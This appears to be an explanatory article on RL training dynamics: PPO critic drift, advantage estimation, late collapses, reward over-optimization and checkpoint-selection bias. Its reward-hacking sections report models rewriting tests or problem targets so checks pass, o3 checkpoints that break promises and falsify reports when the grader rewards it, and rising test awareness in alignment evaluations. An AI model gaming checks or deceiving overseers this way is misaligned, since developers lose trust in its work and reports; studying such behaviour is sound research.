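| Return after turning left | 100 | 300 |
| Return after turning right | 200 | 200 |
| Return from the fork | 150 | 250 |
| One-step advantage of left | −50 | +50 |
| One-step advantage of right | +50 | −50 |

The stale estimate makes turning left, the worse action, look better. If the next update raises the probability of turning left to 60%, the expected return from the fork falls from 150 to 140.

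If the critic overestimates the value of a path, the error may correct itself, because the robot takes that path more often and the critic gets more data about it. An underestimate of a good path can last longer, because the policy learns to avoid that path and the critic gets little data that could correct the estimate.

An error does less harm when it shifts both actions' advantages by the same amount. Suppose the critic is right about both paths but still gives the fork 250 instead of 150. The advantages are then −150 for left and −50 for right, so both are too low by 100. On average, the update still favors right as much as it should, because lowering both actions' scores equally doesn't change their probabilities. The error only makes individual updates noisier.

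Extra training can help the critic keep up. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter language model and got better results with two critic updates per batch than with one. PPO's clipping may also help. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) points out that clipping blocks excessive changes to the policy while the critic keeps learning from the same batch.

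### Advantage estimation and fading rewards

How much a critic's errors matter depends on how PPO computes advantages. The usual method is generalized advantage estimation (GAE). It starts with the one-step difference between what happened and what the critic predicted:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, V is the critic's prediction and γ is the discount factor. The advantage adds up the differences from this step onward, with shrinking weights:

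Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the advantage is the one-step difference, which depends heavily on the critic's prediction for the next state. At λ = 1, the predictions for later states cancel out, leaving the policy's actual return minus V(sₜ). Lower values make the advantages less noisy but more affected by the critic's bias.

Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an answer, with no discounting. Only the last temporal-difference error contains that reward, and its weight in the advantage of a token k positions before the last one is λ^k.

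| Tokens before the end | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 100% |
| 1,000 | Almost zero | 0.004% | 100% |

With λ = 0.95, a token 1,000 places before the end gets almost no direct signal from the reward. Its advantage comes from changes in the critic's predictions over the next hundred tokens or so. This works well if the critic is accurate, but otherwise the critic's errors distort the model's updates. Many programs also use the same λ to compute the critic's training targets, so the targets for early tokens come mostly from the critic's own predictions for later ones.

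Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, put this into a mathematical bound. They measure how far the critic's weights are from the weights that would best fit the current policy. Without discounting, the bias that this gap can add to the policy update is proportional to

1 − λᴴ⁻¹

where H is the number of steps in an episode. For 101 steps, the factor is 0.994 at λ = 0.95 and zero at λ = 1. Even at λ = 1, errors in the critic still add noise. The proof assumes that the critic is able to represent the true values, so it does not cover ordinary neural-network training.

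A developer can also adjust λ to the length of each answer. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) sets λ to 1 − 1/(0.4L) for an answer of L tokens. The final difference then keeps about 8% of its weight at the first token, whether the answer has 1,000 tokens or 10,000.

### A bad critic at the start of training

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, which ByteDance researchers published in March 2025, attributes PPO's early failure on long chains of reasoning to two biases in the critic.

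The first bias arises because developers often initialize the critic as a copy of a reward model, which has learned to score complete answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. If it scores an answer at 0.2 halfway through and 0.8 at the end, the tokens in between seem to have improved the answer, even if its chance of being right never changed. These false gains add up along the answer, so the earliest tokens get the most inflated advantages. The researchers found that this pushed the model toward shorter answers, which left less room for reasoning.

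The second bias is the fading reward. The baseline used λ = 0.95 for answers that could be thousands of tokens long.

The paper's method, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), addresses each bias separately. Before reinforcement learning starts, it freezes the policy and trains the critic to predict the final rewards of that policy's answers. During reinforcement learning, it uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ for the policy's advantages.

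The reported AIME score rose from 5.6 to 49.0, but the 5.6 comes from runs with a context limit of 8,000 tokens, and the 49.0 matches a run with a limit of 16,000. The table compares methods at the 8,000-token limit.

| Method | AIME score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| PPO with critic pretraining | 29.4 |
| VC-PPO (critic pretraining and separate λ values) | 41.9 |

This is good evidence that a bad critic can ruin PPO. It doesn't show that drift causes performance to decline late in training, because the critic was wrong from the start.

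### Critic error later in training

To show that drift causes a late decline, researchers would have to find the critic's error growing before performance falls. In most tasks they can't compute the correct values to compare with the critic's. Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, could do so because they used Four Rooms, a small grid world in which an agent has to reach a goal in another room. PPO's performance collapsed partway through training:

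- **Around round 50**, the critic overestimated the value of states along the left wall.
- **By round 60**, the policy had learned to avoid the bottom room.
- **Around round 80**, performance suddenly dropped.
- **Around round 90**, the policy no longer acted well in the bottom room, and the true value of those states had fallen sharply.

Performance later recovered, but only because the agent avoided the bottom room. It never learned the best policy, which sometimes goes through that room.

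In this case, the critic's error appeared before the policy got worse, as expected if drift is the cause. The policy had also stopped visiting the states where the critic was wrong, so the critic had no data there to correct its estimates.

Sandhu and Parr then changed PPO so that the critic evaluates one fixed policy for several rounds while a second, changing policy collects the data. The new version replaces the fixed policy only when the critic's estimates have settled or a time limit has passed. It made 40 replacements in 195 rounds, overestimated values less and found the best policy. On 16 Atari games, it scored significantly higher than PPO on six and significantly lower on none. On 12 simulated control tasks, its median score was about the same as PPO's. These are final scores, so they don't show how often the method prevented a late decline.

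They also prove that an update's true improvement is at least

(estimated advantage − critic error) / (1 − γ)

where both quantities are averages over the states and actions of the new policy. If the estimated advantage is 0.02 and the error is 0.03, the bound is negative, so the new policy could be worse than the old one. A critic can be accurate in every state that the old policy visits and still mislead the update, because the new policy may go elsewhere.

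For larger tasks, researchers often track explained variance, which compares the critic's predictions with the returns:

1 − variance(return − prediction) / variance(return)

If the returns have a variance of 0.25 and the critic's prediction errors have a variance of 0.10, explained variance is 0.6. A critic that always predicts the same number scores zero, and a negative score means the prediction errors vary more than the returns themselves.

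By this measure, critics often improve during training. In *EVPO*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on two grid games, a shopping task and math problems. In the grid game Sokoban, explained variance was low for about the first 150 steps. In three of the four tasks, the critic became useful more often as training went on. The exception was the other grid game, FrozenLake, where the critic got worse around step 80, about when learning stalled. The timing alone doesn't show which change caused the other.

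Pan and colleagues also tested whether critic errors cause worse performance by adding random noise to a fully trained critic's predictions. Performance fell as the noise increased and collapsed completely at the highest level. The noise at that level had a standard deviation of 10, while a typical value in this task was about 0.5, so the test shows the effect of an extremely bad critic, not of ordinary drift.

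Explained variance can also hide the critic's errors within an answer. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) compares critics' predictions with Monte Carlo values, which are averages of sampled returns. The critic's prediction often barely changed from one point in an answer to the next, even when the Monte Carlo value changed sharply. Such a critic can distinguish easy prompts from hard ones but can't identify which step of an answer went wrong.

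### Late collapses that changes to the critic prevented

In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence from language models. They trained models with 9 billion parameters on programming, math and search tasks. Standard PPO and three variants each collapsed on at least one task after reaching good scores.

One problem was how the critic handled truncated answers, which hit the length limit before they are finished. Developers sometimes leave these out of training because their rewards are noisy. But if the critic never trains on them, it predicts the average reward of finished answers only. Suppose finished answers get an average reward of 0.5 and truncated ones get 0. If the share of truncated answers rises from 10% to 90%, the true average falls from 0.45 to 0.05, but the critic still predicts 0.5.

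This is value drift, and it can reinforce itself. If the critic estimates 0.5 when the true average is 0.05, a finished answer that earns 0.4 has an advantage of −0.1, so training makes it less likely even though it is far better than average. In a run that left truncated answers out of both the policy's and the critic's training, nearly all answers ended up truncated. The average reward of the finished answers rose, but the overall reward stayed low. Keeping truncated answers in the critic's training helped, but it did not prevent every collapse.

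The other problem is that rewards vary much more on some prompts than on others, so a few noisy prompts can dominate the critic's training. EasyPPO weights each prompt in inverse proportion to the standard deviation of its rewards. It also splits each batch into four critic updates, which limits how much one extreme answer can affect the rest.

Zhou and colleagues compared three EasyPPO runs on the programming task with three PPO runs that handled truncated answers the same way. Two of the PPO runs collapsed, but none of the EasyPPO runs did. The methods differed only in how they trained the critic, so this is strong evidence that critic training can determine whether a late collapse occurs.

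It is weaker evidence for the loop of biased advantages, because all of these runs used λ = 1, where errors in the critic should mostly add noise. The collapses may have resembled those from noisy updates more than the case of the stale estimate at the fork.

Going back to a saved checkpoint would have recovered much of the loss on some tasks. At their best checkpoints, EasyPPO scored 65.5 on AIME and standard PPO scored 64.1. The gap was larger on the programming task, where EasyPPO scored 14.8 and standard PPO scored 12.9.

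### Collapses that the critic does not explain

Qi and colleagues found that the policy's side of PPO can also cause a collapse. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 math problems it could already solve, so its reward should have approached 100%. With λ = 1, PPO's reward rose and then collapsed.

They stopped this collapse and made training stable without changing how the critic learned. They limited the absolute change in each token's probability instead of clipping the ratio between its new and old probabilities, and used the same limit for likely and unlikely tokens.

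Lowering λ to 0.99 made training unstable again. The critic was predicting values below 0 and above 1, although every reward was either 0 or 1. Restricting its predictions to between 0 and 1 restored stability. In this one setup, then, the critic's errors did serious harm only when the advantages relied on its predictions for later states.

The results also show how a developer could miss a bad critic. When the critic's training targets included its own earlier predictions, explained variance measured against those targets quickly approached 1 while training was still unstable, because it mostly measured how well the critic matched its own predictions. Explained variance is more informative when developers measure it against the rewards the policy actually received.

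Even then, a good explained variance score does not guarantee a stable policy. In one of the search runs by Zhou and colleagues, explained variance stayed positive while performance declined. In a programming run with the same PPO variant, explained variance came close to 1 only after the policy had collapsed.

The policy's decline can also cause a bad critic late in training, as in most of the experiments by Moalla and colleagues. On Phoenix, the critic's feature rank was still high when the policy collapsed, although a high rank doesn't prove that the critic's predictions were accurate.

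GRPO is the clearest counterexample because it has no critic to drift. In experiments by Hou and colleagues, standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, but it was stable with a stricter limit on which tokens could affect the update.

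## Can the reward rise while behaviour gets worse?

The training reward can keep rising while the policy becomes less useful, because the reward is usually a proxy for what the developers want. The optimizer reinforces behavior that raises the proxy, even if that behavior doesn't serve the intended goal. This can happen when training works as designed, unlike the declines described so far, in which the network stops learning, an update damages the policy, or the critic's estimates are wrong.

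When the reward rises while behaviour gets worse, researchers call it over-optimization, or reward hacking if the policy exploits a flaw in the reward. Experiments have produced it with learned reward models, AI graders and automatic tests.

### Measuring over-optimization with a gold reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. PPO then trains a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. To find out when this training stops improving the answers, researchers would need people to judge new answers throughout training, which is expensive.

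Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using a large reward model in place of the people:

1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer it scored higher.
2. Smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of these comparisons.
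3. The researchers optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked both scores. The gold score did not affect the optimization.

They optimized using either PPO, with no penalty for moving away from the original model, or best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model.

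With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the original and the optimized policy. The gain in gold score, R, closely followed these curves:

PPO: R = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β have different values for each method. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and β measures how strongly over-optimization lowers it. The table shows the results of the PPO formula for the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.5.

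| KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 16 | 4.0 | 1.23 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 100 | 10.0 | −1.51 |

Under the PPO formula, the model has lost its whole gain when d reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak, whatever the constants. In these experiments, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If both patterns hold, a run about 2.7 times as long as the best one ends up no better than the original model.

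Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy did not over-optimize more. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

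Penalizing the policy for moving away from the original model did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. The penalty only kept the policy from moving as far, which had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Why the gold score falls

Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for lucky errors, and the expected gain in gold score is the gain in proxy score times

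variance(gold) / (variance(gold) + variance(error))

If the variances are equal, a proxy gain of 2 means a gold gain of 1, so the gold score still rises, but by half as much as the proxy score.

Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the proxy may learn to reward length. The policy can then produce answers much longer than any in the comparisons, past the point where extra length helps. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

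The gold model is itself only a stand-in for people. The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model's labels, but real people's labels can also differ from what those people want.

### What later experiments confirm and revise

The PPO formula also fits results from methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score and found that the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length during training did not remove over-optimization, so length can't fully explain it.

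Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the curves. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. Its experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score rose linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. By this rule, going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons raises that score more than going from 30,000 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted almost as well.

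Their theory also implies that the useful amount of optimization grows only with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons would justify increasing the KL divergence by only about 2.3. However, they tested best-of-n sampling and an idealized form of reinforcement learning, not actual policy training. Gao and colleagues had found that PPO needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so developers can't use the 2.3 figure directly as a limit for PPO.

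### Gaming a reward that a program checks

A program that checks answers can reward bad behaviour, as a learned reward model can, even though its rules are fixed. The rules cover only part of what the developers want, and in coding tasks the model being trained may be able to edit the files that contain them.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment where the reward can rise while behaviour gets worse. It uses a version of the Countdown number game in which each number must be used exactly once. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The researchers also check each answer against the original problem, but don't use this true reward in training.

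In one problem, the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10, and the target was 57. After several failed attempts, one model changed the target to 175, which is 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. Another rewrote the test so that it accepted any answer. Both edits made the test pass without solving the problem.

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with GRPO, and two learned to cheat. In a second experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model. They had kept every solution that passed its test, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2% of these were cheats. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not cheated in the first experiment, cheated on up to 96% of problems after GRPO in the second. Its proxy reward rose during training while its true reward fell.

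The cheating examples caused this. When the researchers removed them before fine-tuning and repeated the same GRPO training, cheating stayed near zero and the true reward rose to about 0.78. The model could still learn to solve the problems, so the decline did not come from lost plasticity.

However, Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated, even after fine-tuning on the contaminated examples. The setup also makes cheating unusually easy, because the prompt includes both the test and a statement that the model will be rewarded only if the test passes.

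*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same environment and also found that training on the proxy alone quickly led to cheating. Adding a training signal based on human demonstrations largely prevented it. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then returned to near zero.

A checker does not have to be editable for correctness to fall. Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of answers that are accepted and correct is then

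p(1 − q)

Suppose the checker accepts 50% of answers at first, and 20% of those are wrong, so 40% of all answers are correct. If it later accepts 90%, but 60% of those are wrong, only 36% are correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports training runs in which acceptance kept rising while correctness eventually fell. It also points out that the training record is the same whichever accepted answers are wrong. Developers therefore can't detect the decline by analysing the reward curve alone and need to check the answers separately.

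*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on rewards from flawed checkers while an exact checker scored every answer. In every replication, the model trained with one of the lenient checkers earned a lower true reward than a model trained on the exact reward, and the difference was significant in most replications.

### Does training make models seek reward?

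A model can learn one trick, such as editing a test, without any general tendency to pursue reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for the general tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what earns reward from the grader, the process that scores the model's outputs.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because graders usually reward what developers want, so a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers. To tell these apart, the researchers gave models false beliefs in which what the grader rewards conflicts with what others want.

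They fine-tuned two copies of the same checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotes in Python code and users preferred double quotes. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both kinds of quotes work equally well in Python. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks and calculated

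grader gap = rate of single quotes in the first copy − rate in the second

If the rates are 70% and 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. A negative gap would mean that the model favored the users' preference. The documents have to describe both preferences because a model that learns only about the grader's might treat it as the users' preference too.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run in the training of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. They tested three choices of coding style in 14 sets of coding tasks, and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. In all three pairings, the average gap in the grader's favor was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one. (The averages use log-odds, which keep rates near 0% or 100% from hiding a change.) Pairings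 without the grader changed much less, so the later checkpoints were not simply more responsive to every authority in the documents. The increase was clear in two of the four main task sets and mixed in the other two.

The researchers then tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed this. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

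| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In a second test, where the model could falsify a report, the difference was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

To check the method, the team measured two models that another organization had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding-style choice, the average gap rose from 33 points to 86 after one model learned to cheat, and from 2 to 15 for the other. The method therefore seems to detect something related to reward hacking.

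The invented documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. At the early checkpoint, both copies broke promises less often than the model did before it saw any documents, perhaps because the documents drew attention to honesty. A later checkpoint might also recall the documents better. The researchers examined this and other explanations and found that none accounted well for the trend. But the evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, so reward-seeking may develop differently in other runs or on other tasks.

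These results also don't show a late decline. The late checkpoint might have been better at the tasks it was trained on, but its honesty had come to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI, reports a related change in the same run. In alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one test, where the model could hide power-seeking answers from a safety board, its reasoning about oversight and rewards increased during training, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started.

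### When the reward peaks too late

If the proxy reward never falls, the checkpoint with the highest reward is the last one. The best checkpoint may have come much earlier.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a 7-billion-parameter model trained to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and an AI grader decided which criteria the answer met. The researchers compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models applied the same rubrics to the answers, but its scores did not affect training.

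In training with the weak grader, that grader's score was highest at or just before the last checkpoint, while the panel's score peaked around the middle of training. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, also fell after peaking at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger grader, the HealthBench score kept rising and reached 0.316 at the last checkpoint.

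The weak grader's mistakes mattered more as training went on. At each test, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the grader had just begun to accept. In the medical run, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. In a typical mistake, the grader accepted an answer that contained only one of the two things a criterion required.

The researchers also found a possible warning sign that needs no outside graders. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the same answers were without it. This difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Each setup had only one run, so it is unclear how reliable this signal is.

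A better grader doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. When the panel models used the rubric, they preferred the final medical checkpoint trained with the stronger grader to the original model on 85.8% of questions. When the same models judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

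The rubrics may explain this disagreement. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. HealthBench also uses rubrics that mostly reward inclusion, so its rising score could hide the same problem. The judgments without a rubric came from AI models too, and doctors or patients might disagree with them.

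## Is picking the best-scoring checkpoint a form of optimization?

Picking the checkpoint with the highest evaluation score is a form of optimization because it searches a set of policies for the one that scores best. But it is far weaker than gradient training, which can produce new policies, because it can only choose among existing ones, such as 20 saved checkpoints.

Picking the highest-scoring checkpoint favors lucky checkpoints as well as good ones, so the winner's score tends to overstate its true performance. The size of this selection bias depends on how many checkpoints the developer compares, how noisy the scores are, and how much the checkpoints differ in true performance.

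### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints of a language model on 36 math problems each, and every checkpoint has a true success rate of 50%. It then makes no difference which one the developer picks, but the scores still vary by chance. The standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 36) = 0.083

or 8.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate. The selection bias is therefore 1.87 × 8.3, or about 16 points, and the winner will typically score around 66%. With 500 problems, the standard error is 2.2 points and the bias is about 4 points.

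*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the winning checkpoint's score tends to overstate its true performance, even when each score is unbiased by itself. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let W be the winner and B the checkpoint that is truly best. W's score is at least as high as B's, but its true performance is no higher than B's, so W's score must overstate W's performance by at least as much as B's score overstates B's. B's score is unbiased and B is the same checkpoint however the scores turn out, so B's overstatement averages zero. W's overstatement therefore averages zero or more. The proof does not require the errors to be normal or independent.

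The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. For equally good candidates with independent normal errors, it is 0.56 standard errors with 2 candidates, 1.54 with 10 and 2.51 with 100.

Equally good candidates are close to the worst case. When one checkpoint is clearly better than the others, it usually wins on merit, and its score needs no luck. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, give figures for three options spaced evenly apart. The bias is 0.85 standard errors when the options are equal, 0.54 when neighbors differ by one standard error and 0.07 when they differ by three. (The original paper printed lower values for the unequal cases.)

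Normal errors are a reasonable assumption for the number of problems solved when the success rate is near 50%. The assumption is less accurate for a robot that usually walks well but occasionally falls at the first step. For large tests, the exact shape of the error distribution matters less. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that when equally good models all answer the same questions, the bias eventually shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions then halve it.

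### How much of the winner's lead is real?

Real checkpoints usually differ in quality. Suppose their true success rates are normally distributed around 50%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The scores then vary for two reasons, real differences and chance, and the share of the variance that comes from real differences is

2² / (2² + standard error²)

With 36 problems, this is 4 / (4 + 69), or about 5%. With 500 problems, it is 4 / (4 + 5), or about 44%.

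As with random errors in a proxy reward, we should expect the same share of the winner's lead over the average checkpoint to be real. If the winner leads by 10 points on 36 problems, its expected true lead is only about half a point. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) notes that animal breeders use the same equation. If only 5% of the variation in a trait is heritable, the offspring of parents chosen for it keep only 5% of their parents' advantage. The offspring's advantage corresponds to the winning checkpoint's lead on new test questions.

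The table shows what the developer can expect when picking the best of 20 such checkpoints.

| | 36 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one score | 8.3 points | 2.2 points |
| Winner's observed lead over the average | 16.0 points | 5.6 points |
| Share of the lead that is real | 5% | 44% |
| Winner's true lead over the average | 0.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Selection bias | 15.1 points | 3.1 points |

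The truly best of the 20 checkpoints would be about 3.7 points above average. Even with a test of only 36 problems, picking the top scorer therefore gains some of that difference on average compared with picking at random. But it would be a mistake to report the winning score as the policy's performance.

Smith and Winkler recommend correcting for this with Bayesian methods, which here means shrinking each checkpoint's lead to 5% or 44% of its observed size. When the test is the same length for every checkpoint, all the leads shrink by the same factor, so the winner stays the same. The correction gives a more accurate estimate of the winner's performance but does not help find a better checkpoint.

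These figures assume that the true rates and the errors are normally distributed, that the errors are independent and that every score has the same standard error. They also depend heavily on the true rates having a standard deviation of 2 points. If it were 20 points, perhaps because some checkpoints came after a collapse, about 85% of the winner's lead would be real even with 36 problems.

### Selection bias in real training runs

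Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured the bias directly in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They used 75 runs of supervised fine-tuning on math and commonsense questions, each with between 10 and 31 checkpoints. For each run, they randomly split the test questions in half, picked the checkpoint that scored best on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. They repeated this with 200 splits per run.

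The best-scoring checkpoint beat the last checkpoint by an average of 1.33 points on the half used to choose it. On the other half, it led by only 0.05 points (95% confidence interval −0.22 to 0.34), so nearly all of the apparent gain was selection bias.

The checkpoints in these runs were similar in quality. The median gap between the best and worst scores in a run was 3.5 points, and part of that gap was due to chance. PPO checkpoints can differ much more. In the robot experiments by Echevarrieta and colleagues, choosing a checkpoint using only five test episodes usually found a better policy than keeping the last one. The two findings are compatible because a small test can detect a large decline but can't reliably rank nearly equal checkpoints.

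### How strong is a choice among 20?

One way to measure the strength of a search is to count the bits needed to specify its choice. Specifying one of n checkpoints takes at most log₂(n) bits, or about 4.3 bits for 20 checkpoints.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, connect this information to selection bias. Let I be the mutual information between the choice and the scores, which measures how much the choice depends on chance variation in the scores. If each score has a standard error of σ, and large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the bias is at most

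σ√(2I)

Here I is in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). With 20 equally good checkpoints and independent errors, the choice depends entirely on chance, so I is ln(20), or 3.0 nats. The limit is then 2.45 standard errors, and the actual bias is 1.87. If one checkpoint is so good that it would win on almost any set of questions, I is close to zero, so the bias must be small too.

Another measure is how far selection shifts the distribution of results. Suppose a developer repeats a whole training run 20 times, independently, and keeps the policy with the highest score. This is best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues applied to answers, but here each draw is a policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the KL divergence between the distribution of winners and the distribution of single draws is at most

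ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

For n = 20, the formula gives 2.05 nats. The true divergence can be much smaller, although earlier papers treated the formula as exact. Suppose half of all runs succeed and the score shows only whether a run succeeded. The best of 20 runs is almost certain to be a success, but the divergence is only about 0.69 nats, and adding more runs never raises it above ln(2).

The 2.05 nats describe a distribution over policies, so developers can't compare the figure directly with the KL divergence between two language models' answers.

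Picking the best of n runs makes any kind of policy at most n times as likely as it is in a single run. If one run in 1,000 produces a certain behavior, the chance that the best of 20 runs has it is at most 2%, even if the behavior guarantees a perfect score.

### Why checkpoints from one run offer less choice

Checkpoints from the same run are not independent. Neighboring ones share most of their training and often succeed or fail on the same problems. If the test happens to contain easy problems, all their scores rise together, which doesn't change the ranking.

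Correlated errors make the selection bias smaller. If the errors of any two checkpoints have correlation ρ, the bias for equally good checkpoints is √(1 − ρ) times as large as with independent errors. With ρ = 0.8, the bias in the opening example falls from 16 points to 7 with 36 problems, and from 4 points to 2 with 500.

Similarity also limits the real gain. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers tend to be very similar, which lets researchers reuse a test set for longer before its scores become misleading. Two classifiers that are 85% similar can differ in accuracy by at most 15 points. If the learning rate has fallen to zero and the last five checkpoints are identical, choosing among them has no effect.

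The bound of 2.05 nats assumes independent draws, so it does not strictly apply to 20 checkpoints from one run. The twentyfold limit still holds on average, because the chosen checkpoint can have a behavior only if at least one of the 20 has it. Within a single run, the increase may be much smaller. For example, if a behavior appears in one run out of 1,000 but is then in all 20 checkpoints, choosing among them leaves its chance at 0.1%.

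### Seeds, settings and repeated evaluation

Developers often also compare several runs. If they save 20 checkpoints per run and use 10 random seeds for each of 5 versions of the training settings, they have 1,000 candidates. Choosing one gives up to 10 bits of information. If all 1,000 were equally good and had independent errors, the expected bias would rise to about 27 points with 36 problems and about 7 points with 500.

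Adding seeds usually gives more variety to choose from than adding checkpoints from the same run, because policies from different seeds share less training. Retesting the same checkpoint makes its estimated score more accurate if the results are averaged, but keeping only the highest result just adds luck.

Bias can also accumulate over successive decisions, according to *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023). Suppose a developer keeps a change to the training settings whenever the measured score improves. One change lowers the true success rate by 2 points, and the error in the measured difference has a standard deviation of 2 points. The developer will accept this harmful change 16% of the time. When that happens, the change will look like an improvement of about 1 point on average.

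A long search on the same data can eventually make the true result worse. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) describes machine learning as two nested loops. The inner loop trains a model, and the outer loop adjusts its settings to improve a validation score. Cawley and Talbot ran this process on 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each. The validation error fell throughout, but the true error fell for only about 30 to 40 steps of the outer loop and then slowly rose. The gold score follows a similar pattern when PPO optimizes a proxy reward, improving at first and then getting worse.

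Having more settings to adjust often made this worse. Cawley and Talbot compared a method with a separate setting for each input feature to one with a single shared setting. The more flexible method was significantly better on only one of 13 benchmark datasets. On heart disease data, the flexible method had a better validation score but misclassified 22.8% of new cases, compared with 16.7% for the simpler method.

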